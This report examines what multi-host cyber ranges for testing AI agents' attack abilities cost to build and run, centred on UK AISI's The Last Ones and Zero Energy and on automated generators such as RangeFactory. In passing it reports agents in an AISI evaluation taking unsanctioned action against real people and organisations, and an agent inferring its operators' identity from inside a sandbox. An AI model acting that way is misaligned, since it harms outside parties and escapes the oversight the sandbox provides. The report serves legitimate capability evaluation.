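# What it costs to build and run multi-host cyber ranges for testing AI

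## What a multi-host range is and where its costs arise

A multi-host cyber range is an emulated network of several connected machines, laid out so that an attacker must break into one machine to reach another. Organisations that test AI systems use these ranges to learn whether an AI agent (a language model that issues commands through software tools, reads the results and decides what to do next) can carry an intrusion from its starting position to its final objective. The costs of such an end-to-end assessment come from specialists' time, engineering labour, software licences, servers and model usage, and few organisations publish what they spend on any of these.

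Cyber ranges are older than language-model agents. *Pandora* (2020), a paper on a test environment for automated attack tools, repeats a standard description of a range as a realistic setting for "live fire" exercises that train network operators in defence. *Assembling a Cyber Range* (2022) describes a testbed at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee for comparing security products that use machine learning to defend networks. One trial there ran multi-step attacks through a busy business network. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wanted to test AI as the attacker, it found that the available ranges did not quite fit. Some suited the reinforcement-learning systems of the early 2020s, as Ghanem explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), a talk about how the institute built its own. Others were made to teach people, and often limited the possible actions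 to the single weakness the lesson covered.

### What a range contains

The agent works from an attacker machine. In AISI's ranges, and in the range exercises of *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), this machine runs Kali Linux, a version of Linux with intrusion tools preinstalled. The other machines are targets or obstacles, such as web servers, databases, and staff workstations.

The hosts in a range are generally virtual machines or containers, not separate physical computers. A virtual machine is a complete computer emulated in software, and it can run any operating system, including Windows. A container is a lighter, isolated environment that shares the operating system kernel of the computer it runs on, which makes it cheaper than a virtual machine but usually limits it to Linux. This choice strongly affects the cost of a range because most companies run their offices on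 Windows, so imitating their networks usually requires virtual machines.

Firewalls divide the machines into network segments, so the agent cannot see the whole network from where it starts. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its definition, which requires the attacker to use footholds from earlier break-ins to reach targets in separate segments. User and administrator accounts also limit what the agent can reach, and an agent that obtains a more powerful account can go where its first one could not. On Windows networks, these accounts are usually kept in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions across an organisation's machines.

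Some ranges also contain defensive software, such as endpoint protection (a program on each machine that blocks or reports suspicious activity) and network monitoring. Commercial ranges may add simulated everyday traffic. Help Net Security's *Cloud Range lets SOCs benchmark AI agents against human defenders* (2026) describes one product with both licensed security tools and simulated traffic.

The last component is scoring, which has to record how far the agent got and resist shortcuts. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), each agent has 500 rounds and leaves markers on the machines it compromises. The scorer ignores any marker that the agent planted through the software that hosts the range.

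### How it differs from a capture-the-flag task

A capture-the-flag task is a short security puzzle, usually on one or a few machines, solved by finding a hidden string. Scoring is a text comparison, so it costs almost nothing. Ghanem listed several gaps in such tasks. They mostly run on Linux servers. They consist of a handful of containers on a flat network where every machine can reach every other, so the player can find nearly everything with one scan. They have few false trails and rarely any monitoring to evade. He acknowledged that a builder could fix each of these gaps in an existing task, but AISI had mostly come to prefer building from scratch.

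The omissions matter for measurement because an agent can be good at single steps and bad at joining them. The security firm Irregular argues in *CyScenarioBench* that models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they must put the tasks in order or recover from their own errors. Jiang and colleagues found that among runs in which an agent had broken into the entry machine, between 24.5% and 47.0% failed to complete the rest of the path. A test that stopped at the entry machine would have counted those runs as successes.

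A range provides information that a puzzle cannot, but nearly everything that makes this possible (Windows, firewalls, monitoring and a network with some history of use) adds to the cost.

### The life of one range

AISI has published enough about The Last Ones, its simulation of an attack on a small corporate network, for this report to follow the range through most of its lifecycle. Where AISI has published little, the report draws on other ranges.

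Work begins with a threat model, a statement of which attacker and victim the test should represent. The cost at this stage is expert time. The victim here is a weakly defended company. Ghanem said that AISI's ranges assume the attacker already has initial access, because there are many ways to get it and the institute wanted to know what an agent does afterwards. This saves money because the builders don't need to simulate employees opening malicious attachments.

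Designers turn the threat model into a sequence of obstacles. The Last Ones has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. They run from reconnaissance through credential theft, movement between machines and reverse engineering to taking data out of a protected internal database. Designers have to make sure each step yields what the next one needs. Irregular records these dependencies in attack trees, which are diagrams of the conditions each action requires. Ghanem put more weight on a coherent story across the network, in which a document on one machine might reveal something about the architecture elsewhere. He thought this would be very hard to produce with software that assembles ranges from a stock of parts. Design therefore takes more expert time, and AISI got some of it from the security company SpecterOps, whose page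 *Cyber Ranges for AI* carries a note from AISI thanking it for designing and building the ranges used in AISI's research on multi-step attacks.

Building a range requires engineers, servers and licences. Ghanem's team decided against containers because, even with extra tooling to imitate firewalls, Windows machines and realistic monitoring would still have been difficult. Instead, it rented or bought powerful physical servers, installed a hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines) and ran the range on it. Tools can shorten the work. In a guide from the security company Elastic, Palmer and Chen use Ludus, which builds and deploys virtual machines from a single configuration file and supports up to 255 separate virtual networks.

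Hosting choices can also make a range less realistic. Nested virtualisation, which means running virtual machines inside another virtual machine, makes a range easier to copy and move. But it worked badly with one group of Windows protections, so AISI switched them off in Zero Energy, its hardest range to date, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Scarce labour also limits construction. Ghanem said good ranges are scarce because the people able to build them are busy defending real networks, which he thought was probably the right use of their time.

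Interpreting an agent's score requires knowing how hard the range is for a person. This information is free for public capture-the-flag tasks because hundreds of players have already tried them, but a custom range has no such history. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a person 20 hours, so a trial with five testers working at that pace would use 100 hours of specialist labour.

The builders must then secure the range so that an agent told to attack cannot attack anything outside it. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. On 1 October it described security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained. Information from outside can also leak in. In an earlier AISI experiment, an agent inside a sandbox worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity, despite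 countermeasures. Securing a range takes security engineers' time, both before the first run and for as long as the range is in use.

Deployment provides a fresh copy of the range for each run, which is one attempt by one agent. Testers need several runs because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's model completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that providers count to measure and charge for model usage. Scores were still rising at that limit, so a tester who cuts the budget to save money may underestimate the model. For some earlier models, AISI compromised by doing 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens and only five of up to 100 million.

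Running a range exposes faults that take engineering time to fix. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that at Zero Energy an infrastructure problem cut one run short and a misconfiguration let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. AISI plans to correct the starting position in future versions. Such a correction makes old scores harder to compare with new ones, and making them comparable again means paying to repeat some runs.

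A range is retired when it no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones, and its useful life is the time until then. In its April evaluation, AISI already expected that ranges without defences would stop distinguishing between the most capable models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that the institute has since built a series of harder ranges. Replacing a range means starting again with a new threat model and a new design.

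### Build cost, running cost and a formula

The owner pays the build cost once, before the first run, and the running cost for each additional run. Upkeep is a separate monthly cost that the owner pays even when nobody is testing a model.

| Cost category | When the owner pays | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time for threat model, design and human trial | Before the first run | F |
| Engineering labour for construction and securing | Before the first run | F |
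| Software licences | Once, by subscription, or by the hour | F, U or H |
| Servers | Once, by the month, or by the hour | F, U or H |
| Staff supervision | While runs are under way | H |
| Model usage | Every run | K |
| Repairs, updates and continuing security work | Every month until retirement | U |

The cost of assessing one model on one range is then:

cost per assessment = (F + U × L) / N + R × (H × W + K)

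F is the build cost, U the monthly upkeep, L the useful life in months, and N the number of models the owner assesses in that time. R is the number of runs per model, H the hosting cost per hour, W the hours per run, and K the model usage per run. H covers the servers and the hourly share of licences and supervision. W and K should be averages over all runs, including failed ones, because an agent that never finishes may use its whole budget.

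A hypothetical range costs $200,000 to build and $5,000 a month to maintain, and its owner assesses ten models over its ten-month life. Each model gets ten runs of 15 hours, at $4 an hour for hosting and $150 of model usage per run. Each assessment's share of the fixed costs is ($200,000 + $5,000 × 10) / 10 = $25,000, and its runs cost 10 × ($4 × 15 + $150) = $2,100. One assessment therefore costs $27,100, and the runs account for less than 8% of it. Only the run length (W) and the model usage cost (K) are close to a real measurement. Help Net Security reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run at Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

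If the same range lasts only five months and the owner still assesses one model a month, the fixed share rises to $45,000 per model. If the range instead lasts its full ten months and serves 100 models, the fixed share falls to $2,500, and the runs make up nearly half of the $4,600 total per model. Which cost dominates depends heavily on N, the number of models assessed, which has little to do with how the range was built.

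If the owner assesses m models a month, N equals m × L, and the fixed share becomes F / (m × L) + U / m. A longer life therefore lowers the build cost per assessment but not the upkeep, while heavier use lowers both.

The formula covers money but not build time. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and a tester who has to assess a new model this month cannot make up that time by spending more.

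### Three views of how to meet the costs

Some people argue that realistic ranges take months of expert work, so a body that wants results it can trust has to pay for hand-built ones. Others, including Jiang and colleagues, argue that software can assemble ranges from reusable parts with little or no expert work on each one. A third group favors buying or sharing ranges so that many testers use the same ones, through either a public body or a vendor such as SpecterOps, which offers dozens of ready-made scenarios and hosts many copies at once.

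These views differ on four points. The most basic is which expense is largest, since cheaper construction helps little if model usage or upkeep costs more. The second is how long a range stays useful. A short life makes an expensive build harder to justify, and it is also a problem for vendors unless they keep adding material, as Help Net Security's *Hack The Box helps enterprises evaluate AI agents for cybersecurity roles* (2026) says one training company does. The third is whether cheap ranges can replace expensive ones or only supplement them, which depends on whether both would rank and measure models in the same way. Finally, it is unclear whether cost explains why few organizations run end-to-end assessments, or whether the others lack something that money would not quickly supply, such as skilled staff or access to models before release.

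## The case that realistic ranges take months of expert work

The strongest advocates of hand-built ranges tend to be people who have built some. Ghanem made their argument most fully in February 2025, when AISI was shifting its commissions from capture-the-flag tasks to full ranges. He wanted to explain why AISI had found no suitable range, although many organisations had already built them.

Part of Ghanem's explanation was that training is probably the largest market for ranges, and a range built around a single lesson contains little that might confuse anyone. He described an attack on a corporate network as almost the reverse, a long exploration in which the attacker tries not to get caught and may chain several weaknesses together without getting anywhere. Ranges made for older AI systems and scripted attack tools fell short because, he said, language-model agents get stuck in different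 places, and those tend to be where adding realism takes the builder extra work.

Even with software that assembles ranges, somebody has to write files like the one in Ghanem's example, a document that reveals the architecture of another part of the network. The writer has to know both parts, decide who in the company would plausibly have kept the document, and make sure that nothing else in the network contradicts it. Ghanem did not say that software could never do this.

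Ghanem also thinks the people who could design ranges are mostly busy defending real networks. He compared ranges with staging environments, the replicas companies use to test changes before making them on live systems. Good replicas are rare too, because keeping one up to date takes engineering time that a security team would rather spend on the live network. Many companies don't think a replica is worth the labour, even though they already have a network to copy and staff who know it. A range builder has to invent the network as well. In the same talk, Ghanem asked anyone in the audience with experience of this kind of building to speak to him afterwards.

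He offered all this as his own theory, without figures. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), which comes from outside AISI, gives him some support. It says experts have traditionally scripted a range's network layout, services and attack scenarios, and calls this slow and costly. But it says this to introduce software that automates the scripting, so it supports Ghanem on how people have built ranges more than on whether they must keep building them that way.

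### Zero Energy

The best-documented recent test of this view is Zero Energy, a range that AISI made public on 1 December 2026. It grew out of a gap that AISI acknowledged after testing Claude Mythos Preview in April, when it said that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools and did not penalise models for setting off alarms. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, AISI planned to simulate hardened networks with endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has the hardening and automated endpoint protection, but Help Net Security reports that it has no security operations centre and that neither a person nor an AI system reacts to the intruder, so five months of work covered only part of the April plan.

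The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, the firm behind its earlier ranges, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on defending networks, helped review the security architecture. The network contains three Active Directory forests, one each for corporate, management, and research and development. A forest is the outermost boundary in Active Directory, and an administrator of one has no automatic power over another. The builders therefore had to set up three sets of accounts, machines and administrators, and decide how the forests would connect. They added single sign-on (one login for many services), a dedicated workstation for privileged administration, signing or encryption of internal traffic, and the endpoint protection. All of these had to work together before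 anyone could test a model against the range.

The agent starts on a Kali Linux machine with a network connection and no account in any of the forests. Its objective is to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain, and AISI tells it nothing else.

The largest change from earlier ranges was that Zero Energy had no planted way in. The designers of The Last Ones wrote the route themselves, so they could check the range by following it. The builders of Zero Energy tried to secure the network as a careful company would and left the agent to find whatever they had missed. This is a more realistic test of discovery, but nobody could know beforehand whether the range was solvable. If every model had failed, AISI could not have known whether the models were too weak or the network had no way through. Without a known route, nobody could set milestones in advance either.

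AISI avoided that problem with two of the three OpenAI models it tested, which solved the range in every run that finished. All three had their cyber safeguards disabled.

| Model | Result | Median time per solve | Median model usage per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 completed runs; a twelfth was cut short | 42.6 hours | $429 |
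| GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved none | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than the 100 million that AISI had allowed for each long attempt at The Last Ones. Help Net Security gives no token count for GPT-6 Astra. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI acknowledged GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

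AISI also said that both Astra models behaved in a way it had not seen in its ranges before. They treated the network as an open research problem, formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. This is probably the best evidence available to advocates of hand-built ranges, because a range assembled from known weaknesses mostly measures whether an agent can recognise and use them. Jiang and colleagues, who build ranges automatically, limit their evaluation to linear chains of publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in containerised networks, where an agent has less reason to experiment. But the range alone doesn't explain the new behaviour, since GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same network and failed. Both the models and the kind of range were new, and the published results can't separate their effects.

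AISI said its findings supported OpenAI's decision to place both Astra models in OpenAI's top risk tier for cyber capability, "Critical". One criterion for that tier is that a model can devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. A test on an undefended network could not have shown whether a model met that criterion, however many copies of it a tester ran. Deciding whether a target is hardened takes judgement, and here reviewers at the NCSC supplied some of that judgement.

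Several headlines compare the five months of building with the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9 rightly objects that this compares building a test with passing it, and doesn't show how human attackers would have done. The objection matters for cost too, because the short solve time is no evidence that the builders worked slowly. They had to build an entire working company network, while the agent needed only one way through it.

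### What went wrong in the build

The range still had several faults after five months of work by specialists. The most serious was the router misconfiguration that gave the models their unintended head start. It let the agent make its connections appear to come from inside the network, so it could reach protected internal services and the servers that control the accounts without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, though it still had no login credentials.

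This meant the runs gave little evidence about whether any model could get through the outer layer the builders had designed. AISI now plans to strengthen the network's isolation and to test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Once it does, it will again be uncertain whether the range can be solved from the outside, as AISI first intended, because no published run shows that it can.

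Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI's review missed the router error. It also says, relaying another outlet's summary, that the NCSC's review of the design found no complete route to the objective. A design review can miss a misconfigured router because it examines the planned network, not the one that was built. Somebody also has to probe the finished range as an attacker would, which takes additional hours from different people.

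The second fault was a known compromise. AISI switched off Windows protections, including Credential Guard, because of nested virtualisation. These protections use a hypervisor to isolate sensitive parts of Windows, such as stored login secrets, from the rest of the system. In a range that already runs in virtual machines, they add another layer of virtualisation. The designers could specify a network with such protections and still be unable to run it on the servers they had chosen. This is a real loss for a range whose selling point is hardening, though nobody has measured how much easier switching them off made the task.

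The third was the GPT-6 Astra run that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short. Losing one run in 24 is not bad, and at $429 for a median solve, the wasted model usage was small, but the loss shows how much has to keep working. Constantin reports that AISI tested the pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Twelve runs at the median length take about 185 hours, and four days have only 96, so AISI must have had at least two copies of the network running at once, and the copies had to behave the same way.

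Those four days also help to explain why AISI builds so far ahead. Ghanem said the institute often has only a short window with a model before its release. A range that takes five months to build has to exist before the model does, so its designers have to guess at the model's abilities. AISI wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

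### The work that needs experts

Much of the work on a range is ordinary systems engineering. A competent administrator can install Windows servers and write firewall rules, and tools can repeat these steps once someone has done them. Four other tasks are harder to delegate or automate.

Threat modelling comes first. It involves choosing an attacker and a victim and deciding what the victim's network would contain. Ghanem said threat modelling was why AISI commissioned its own capture-the-flag tasks before adapting public ones, since the institute thought it knew the risks it cared about better than the organisers of a public competition did. For a hardened network, the threat model also covers the defender. The builders of Zero Energy had to know which protections a well-run company would have, and Thesis9 reports that they followed many standard defensive practices, including threat modelling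 and a security design review. Mistakes at this stage are serious because all the later work depends on the threat model, and building the network well won't make up for modelling the wrong kind of company.

Ghanem thought generators handle consistent accounts and documents badly. Every account needs an owner, a reason to exist and permissions that match the owner's job. Any server mentioned in a document has to exist. In a range with three forests, a leftover password or careless permission in one may open an unplanned way into another, so whoever writes the story also needs to understand its security consequences. Zero Energy avoided some of this work by having no real users, no cloud services and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that build up in a working company. AISI said that a network fully on a company's own premises is unusual today. A critic could say that the institute spent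 five months and still didn't reproduce a typical company's network. An advocate would answer that a typical one would have taken longer, and the published evidence doesn't settle the question.

The next job is to check for unintended routes. Unlike the other jobs, it is open-ended, because the checkers can never be sure they have found every mistake. If the range has a planted route, they look for shortcuts around it. If it doesn't, any path is allowed, and they instead have to separate weaknesses that a real company might have from those that exist only because the network is a simulation, such as the router fault. Finding these weaknesses and telling the two kinds apart both take an experienced attacker's skills.

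AI models may take over some of this work. A rehearsal by a strong model would cost a few hundred dollars at Zero Energy's prices, far less than a week of a specialist's time, and might well have exposed the router fault before the real test. The model would have to be close to the frontier, though. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt despite the easier starting position, so a rehearsal with it would have falsely reassured the builders.

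The last task is a trial by human testers, who must be skilled enough to attack a realistic network and must not have worked on the range, which rules out the most obvious candidates. Ghanem said AISI was putting effort into human baselines for its custom capture-the-flag tasks. Zero Energy has a greater need for them, because AISI describes the range as significantly harder than The Last Ones but, as Thesis9 notes, cannot quantify the difference precisely. Neither Thesis9 nor Help Net Security reports a human solving time.

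### How much labour five months represents

The five months Constantin reports for Zero Energy are elapsed time. They include design, construction and securing with no breakdown, though securing a range against a dangerous agent is a separate expense from making it realistic. Help Net Security and Thesis9 both cover AISI's findings at length, but neither gives a team size or a number of person-months.

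The cost of five months' work depends heavily on the size of the team. Two people working full time would put in 10 person-months, and ten people would put in 50. At an assumed £1,000 per person per day and 20 working days a month, the first team would cost £200,000 and the second £1 million. Some of the five months may also have been spent waiting, for example for reviewers at another agency. AISI built a series of harder ranges after April, so the same staff may have split their time between ranges or reused parts of one in the next.

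UK procurement records give a better idea of the price, though for other ranges. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's public register of contracts, lists a £590,500 contract for cyber range scenarios on critical national infrastructure. The contract ran from 2 January to 30 June 2025. Stotles' *Cyber Evaluations*, a copy of the notice on a tender-tracking site, names the supplier as Hack The Box, a security training company. Hack The Box had to design and build realistic networks and scenarios resembling what an AI agent would face in an end-to-end attack, and make them compatible with Inspect, AISI's evaluation software. A parallel notice, Stotles' *WP 1*, describes the same kind of work for enterprise networks.

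Under an earlier contract, DSIT (2024), AISI's parent department, paid Grey Swan Security £440,000 for about four months of work, from late June to late October 2024. The contract covered a set of private capture-the-flag scenarios and a sequential exercise simulating an end-to-end attack.

These awards come to about £98,000 and £110,000 a month. At £1,000 per person per day, the Hack The Box contract would pay for roughly five people working full time for six months. At £800 it would pay for six, and at £1,500 for just over three. If Zero Energy had cost the same per month, five months would come to between £490,000 and £550,000. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The contract prices include the suppliers' profit and possibly several scenarios each, and they leave out the hours AISI's staff spent specifying and checking the work.

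Even the low end of that estimate, around £250,000, is far more than the cost of model usage. Twelve runs cost about $2,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median and about $5,100 at GPT-6 Astra's. People who say that expert labour makes up most of the cost are therefore very likely right about ranges that few models are tested on. Their case is weaker when a range is reused. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two purpose-built ranges, The Last Ones and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, so the cost of building each range was spread over seven assessments.

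The contracts also fit Ghanem's claim that the skills are scarce. AISI has its own cyber team, yet it or its parent department still hired Grey Swan, Hack The Box and SpecterOps for design and building. The contracts also show that a public body with half a million pounds could find a supplier. Even so, work on the infrastructure contract ended nearly nine months after bidding closed on 4 October 2024.

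Other builders may not need as long as AISI did. AISI set out to make its hardest range, for models it expected to be dangerous, and a tester with a more modest aim might finish sooner. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, says a team built isolated training networks mirroring power-grid systems for the Cyber Fortress 2025 exercise in less than three months, with room for more than 200 participants at once. The team worked from a reference architecture, a set of configurations that others had already tested. This is a vendor's account of its own success, and the range was for human trainees, who are unlikely to search its router for a way out of the exercise. The builders could therefore probably tolerate faults that would ruin an AI evaluation. Even so, the example suggests that builders can save a good part of the time by reusing work from previous projects.

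AISI made a similar point about its own field when it released Inspect Cyber, a tool for creating and running cyber evaluations. It complained that teams often rewrote extensive setup code for each new benchmark. This work is slow but doesn't require a rare expert in corporate networks, and nobody has published how much of Zero Energy's five months it took.

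## The case that automation makes ranges cheap

Advocates of generated ranges can accept that Zero Energy took five months and argue that most of that time went into work software can now do. Deploying machines has been quick for years. Yamin and Katt's *Modeling and Executing Cyber Security Exercise Scenarios in Cyber Ranges* (2022) describes a system used in national competitions and a university class in Norway. Under the right conditions, it could set up a 400-node exercise network in under 40 minutes, including vulnerabilities, simulated attackers and defenders, and background traffic.

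The slow part was composition, which means choosing weaknesses that lead from one machine to the next, placing them in the network, and checking that an attacker can get all the way through. If software can do this too, the builder pays experts once, to create the software and its stock of parts, and each further range costs little more than the computing it uses.

### How RangeFactory composes a range

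Jiang and colleagues at Peking University, Huawei and Southeast University provide the most detailed evidence for this view. They argue that earlier range generators still needed an expert to specify which vulnerabilities can follow which others in an attack. Their system, RangeFactory, uses AI agents to find this out by attacking real software.

Two things can stop a pair of vulnerabilities from working in sequence. The first break-in may not give the attacker enough access for the second. For example, being able to read files doesn't help if the next attack has to run commands. Or the second attack may not work from the compromised machine, perhaps because a firewall blocks a connection or the machine lacks a tool that the attack needs.

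RangeFactory started with 257 vulnerable environments from Vulhub, a public collection of vulnerable software packaged in containers, and CVE-Factory, a system that turns entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities into working test environments. An agent attacked each environment, and a separate verifier checked whether the agent had reached a hidden objective. A second agent then used the foothold to test what an attacker could do next, such as running commands or reaching another network. RangeFactory recorded only the abilities that these tests confirmed. This produced 239 reusable parts, each with its environment, a working attack and a list of what the attack requires and provides. The other 18 environments had missing build files or did not behave reliably.

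Another agent turned public descriptions of company networks into five layouts, each with three tiers and a slot for one vulnerable machine per tier. Combining these with four amounts of background machinery gave 20 configurations, with roughly 7 to 50 machines visible to the attacker. The software then checked 23,789 proposals for filling the slots without starting any machines. It rejected 21,949 because one break-in could not support the next or the attack clashed with the layout, which left 1,840 candidates.

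Finally, RangeFactory deployed every candidate, and an agent with the stored attack instructions tried to complete the whole intrusion within 300 turns and one hour. It succeeded on 1,148 candidates, or 62.4%. These contain only 287 distinct vulnerability chains, each placed in networks of four sizes, so 287 is the fairer number to compare with a count of hand-built ranges.

Jiang and colleagues also tested how much the early filtering helps, using samples of 200 proposals with the same validation budget. When software filled the slots at random, 4.0% of the ranges could be attacked from end to end. Matching parts by their published descriptions raised this to 13.5%, and matching them by what agents had confirmed each break-in gives the attacker raised it to 43.5%. Adding the known conditions for each attack brought it to 60.0%. At these rates, a builder would have to test 25 ranges on average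 to find one that worked if the slots were filled at random, but fewer than two with the full method. The largest gain, 30 percentage points, came from knowing what each break-in gives the attacker, which a human designer would otherwise have to supply.

The full attack at the end is slow, but a builder cannot easily skip it. Of the 200 ranges in the full-method sample, 190 passed checks that their machines and services were working, but agents completed the attack in only 120. In 31 of those 120, the agent succeeded only by trying again after another agent diagnosed a failed attempt. A builder who stopped at the working-services check would have accepted 70 ranges in which no agent had completed the attack.

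### What generation costs

Deploying a candidate and making the first attempt took 16.2 minutes on average. For all 1,840 candidates, that comes to about 497 hours of machine time, the same total that Jiang and colleagues give. That is 26 minutes per accepted range, or about 1.7 hours per distinct chain. Fifty machines working in parallel could finish in roughly ten hours. The total leaves out the earlier attacks on the 257 environments and, because it counts only first attempts, seems to leave out retries.

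Servers for 497 hours would cost about $2,000 at the $4 an hour assumed in the earlier worked example. Jiang and colleagues don't publish what they spent on model usage. If every first attempt had cost $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra at Zero Energy, the total would have been about $309,000, or $269 per accepted range and about $1,080 per distinct chain. This estimate is deliberately high, and the true figure is probably much lower, because the Zero Energy runs lasted a median of 15 hours and the agents there had no instructions to follow.

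Acosta, Kotal and Piplai (2026) do publish model usage in *ScenarioForge*, though for a smaller job. Their system uses a language model to propose a network from a plain-language request. Conventional software then matches each element of the proposal to a stock of installed parts and rejects anything it cannot build. They tested the system on 50 requests, averaging fewer than three routers and about seven other machines each. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it used an average of 41,437 tokens per request and a median of 37 seconds of model time. With Qwen3.8, a smaller open-weight model, it used an average of 89,680 tokens and a median of 94 seconds. All 50 networks could be built with either model. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, the average network would cost about 41 cents with GPT-5.6 Sol.

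Asking GPT-5.6 Sol for the network directly, without the system around it, was even cheaper. With the most detailed prompt, it used 3,225 tokens, or about three cents at the same assumed price. But only 41 of the 50 networks could be built, and only 38 contained everything requested. The saving is tiny compared with the cost of the time somebody would need to find and repair a broken network.

The 41 cents covers only the proposed layout. Once the layout exists, software chooses and orders the challenges from parts that run without a model, so a new scenario may need little further model usage. But making those parts also cost something. They include 85 custom generators, which produce things like login credentials, packet captures, chat logs and support tickets. Acosta and colleagues made the generators with AI assistance and don't say what the models or the people involved cost.

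The generators partly address Ghanem's doubt that assembled ranges could have a coherent story. In one generated scenario, a chat transcript leads to a service holding a wallet file, and submitting that file to another service reveals where to go next. The software tracks which step needs which file, which is enough to make the clues connect, but a company's documents would also have to agree about its staff, projects and history.

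Deployment was also fast. Acosta and colleagues built and checked a separate set of 226 scenarios on one desktop-class Apple computer, taking between 74 seconds and about 12 minutes for each. All 226 passed, compared with 62.4% for RangeFactory, but the checks were easier. They confirmed that services were running, files were in place and firewalls allowed or blocked the right traffic. A script also carried out some challenge steps, but left exploiting vulnerable machines to the participants or separate attack software. Passing these checks therefore doesn't establish that a range can be solved. In Jiang and colleagues' sample, 70 ranges started properly but were never solved.

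### What the audit found

Jiang and colleagues audited a random sample of 150 accepted ranges. In 146 of them (97.3%), the vulnerability still had the same security effect as in its original environment. In 142 (94.7%), the recorded requirements and abilities matched what happened during the attack. If the whole collection is like the sample, about 31 of the 1,148 ranges have a vulnerability whose security effect has changed, and about 61 have a wrong record. These groups may overlap.

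These error rates are probably tolerable for a benchmark that averages over hundreds of ranges. They would be more worrying for a tester with only a few ranges, since one faulty range could change the conclusion about a model.

The audit also didn't look for unintended routes. Jiang and colleagues note that a successful attack proves one path exists but doesn't show whether there are others. Someone still has to do the open-ended search for shortcuts, which takes an experienced attacker's time on a hand-built range. At an assumed half hour per range, checking all 1,148 would take 574 person-hours, or about 14 working weeks. That is more time than the machines spent on the first attempts, and half an hour would be very little for a network of 50 hosts.

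RangeFactory also rejects some good ranges. Jiang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to validate the candidates, and when they gave 150 of the rejects to Kimi-K3, a stronger model, it completed 12. Validating with a better model would therefore waste fewer candidates, but recovering 8% of the rejects wouldn't change costs much.

### Two other approaches

RangeFactory and ScenarioForge use language models at different points. *Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios* (Skandylas and Asplund, 2026) uses logic instead. The user specifies the groups of machines the network should contain, such as a set of web servers and a login service, and rules about how the groups relate. A program called Alloy then finds the arrangements that satisfy the rules, which is a form of constraint-based synthesis.

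The system then adds locks, which are barriers between parts of the network, and keys, such as passwords or SSH keys (files that let their holder log in to another machine). The algorithm always puts each key somewhere the attacker can reach before opening its lock, so nobody has to check by hand that the puzzle can be solved. Generating 25 networks took 46 seconds, and generating 125 took about 17 minutes. A single specification with 12 groups of machines allowed around 11.5 million different networks.

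These times cover only generating the descriptions, not building the machines. Skandylas and Asplund can also turn the descriptions into virtual machines, but then the guarantee holds only if every vulnerability has a working exploit and no exploit takes down a machine or a connection. Failures of these kinds led Jiang and colleagues to run the whole attack.

The experts' work shifts to writing specifications, which describe each type of machine group, including its software and vulnerabilities, what an attacker needs to exploit each vulnerability, and what the attacker gains. Skandylas and Asplund count one line to add a vulnerable service and one for each vulnerability, but on virtual machines each service and each vulnerability also needs an installation script. They tested the generator with three types of group containing six vulnerabilities each, so nearly all the variety in those millions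 of networks comes from rearranging this small set.

*ARCER* (Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues, 2025) automates a later stage. The user describes the range in ordinary language, and a language model writes the configuration file for a platform that deploys ranges. The model looks up the platform's documentation as it works, runs its draft through a syntax checker, and corrects any errors the checker finds. If the user approves, the system then deploys the range.

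Lupinacci and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to turn written descriptions of ranges into files for CyRIS, an existing open-source platform. Experts wrote 20 descriptions of increasing complexity. The system produced valid files for 18 of them within three attempts, though only four were right the first time. The experts checked the 18 by hand and found that five departed from the request. In two, something important such as a simulated attack was set up wrongly, and the other three had minor faults. None left out a requested machine. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has long been superseded, so a current model might well need fewer corrections.

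Lupinacci and colleagues' system mostly saves the labour of writing configuration files, because the experts' descriptions already contained the design. They say it can also invent a sensible scenario from a short request, but the 20 tests don't measure this. People still had to write the descriptions and cut the documentation to 28 pages by removing irrelevant ones. The system also can't tell beforehand whether CyRIS supports a request, and CyRIS supports only one network layout.

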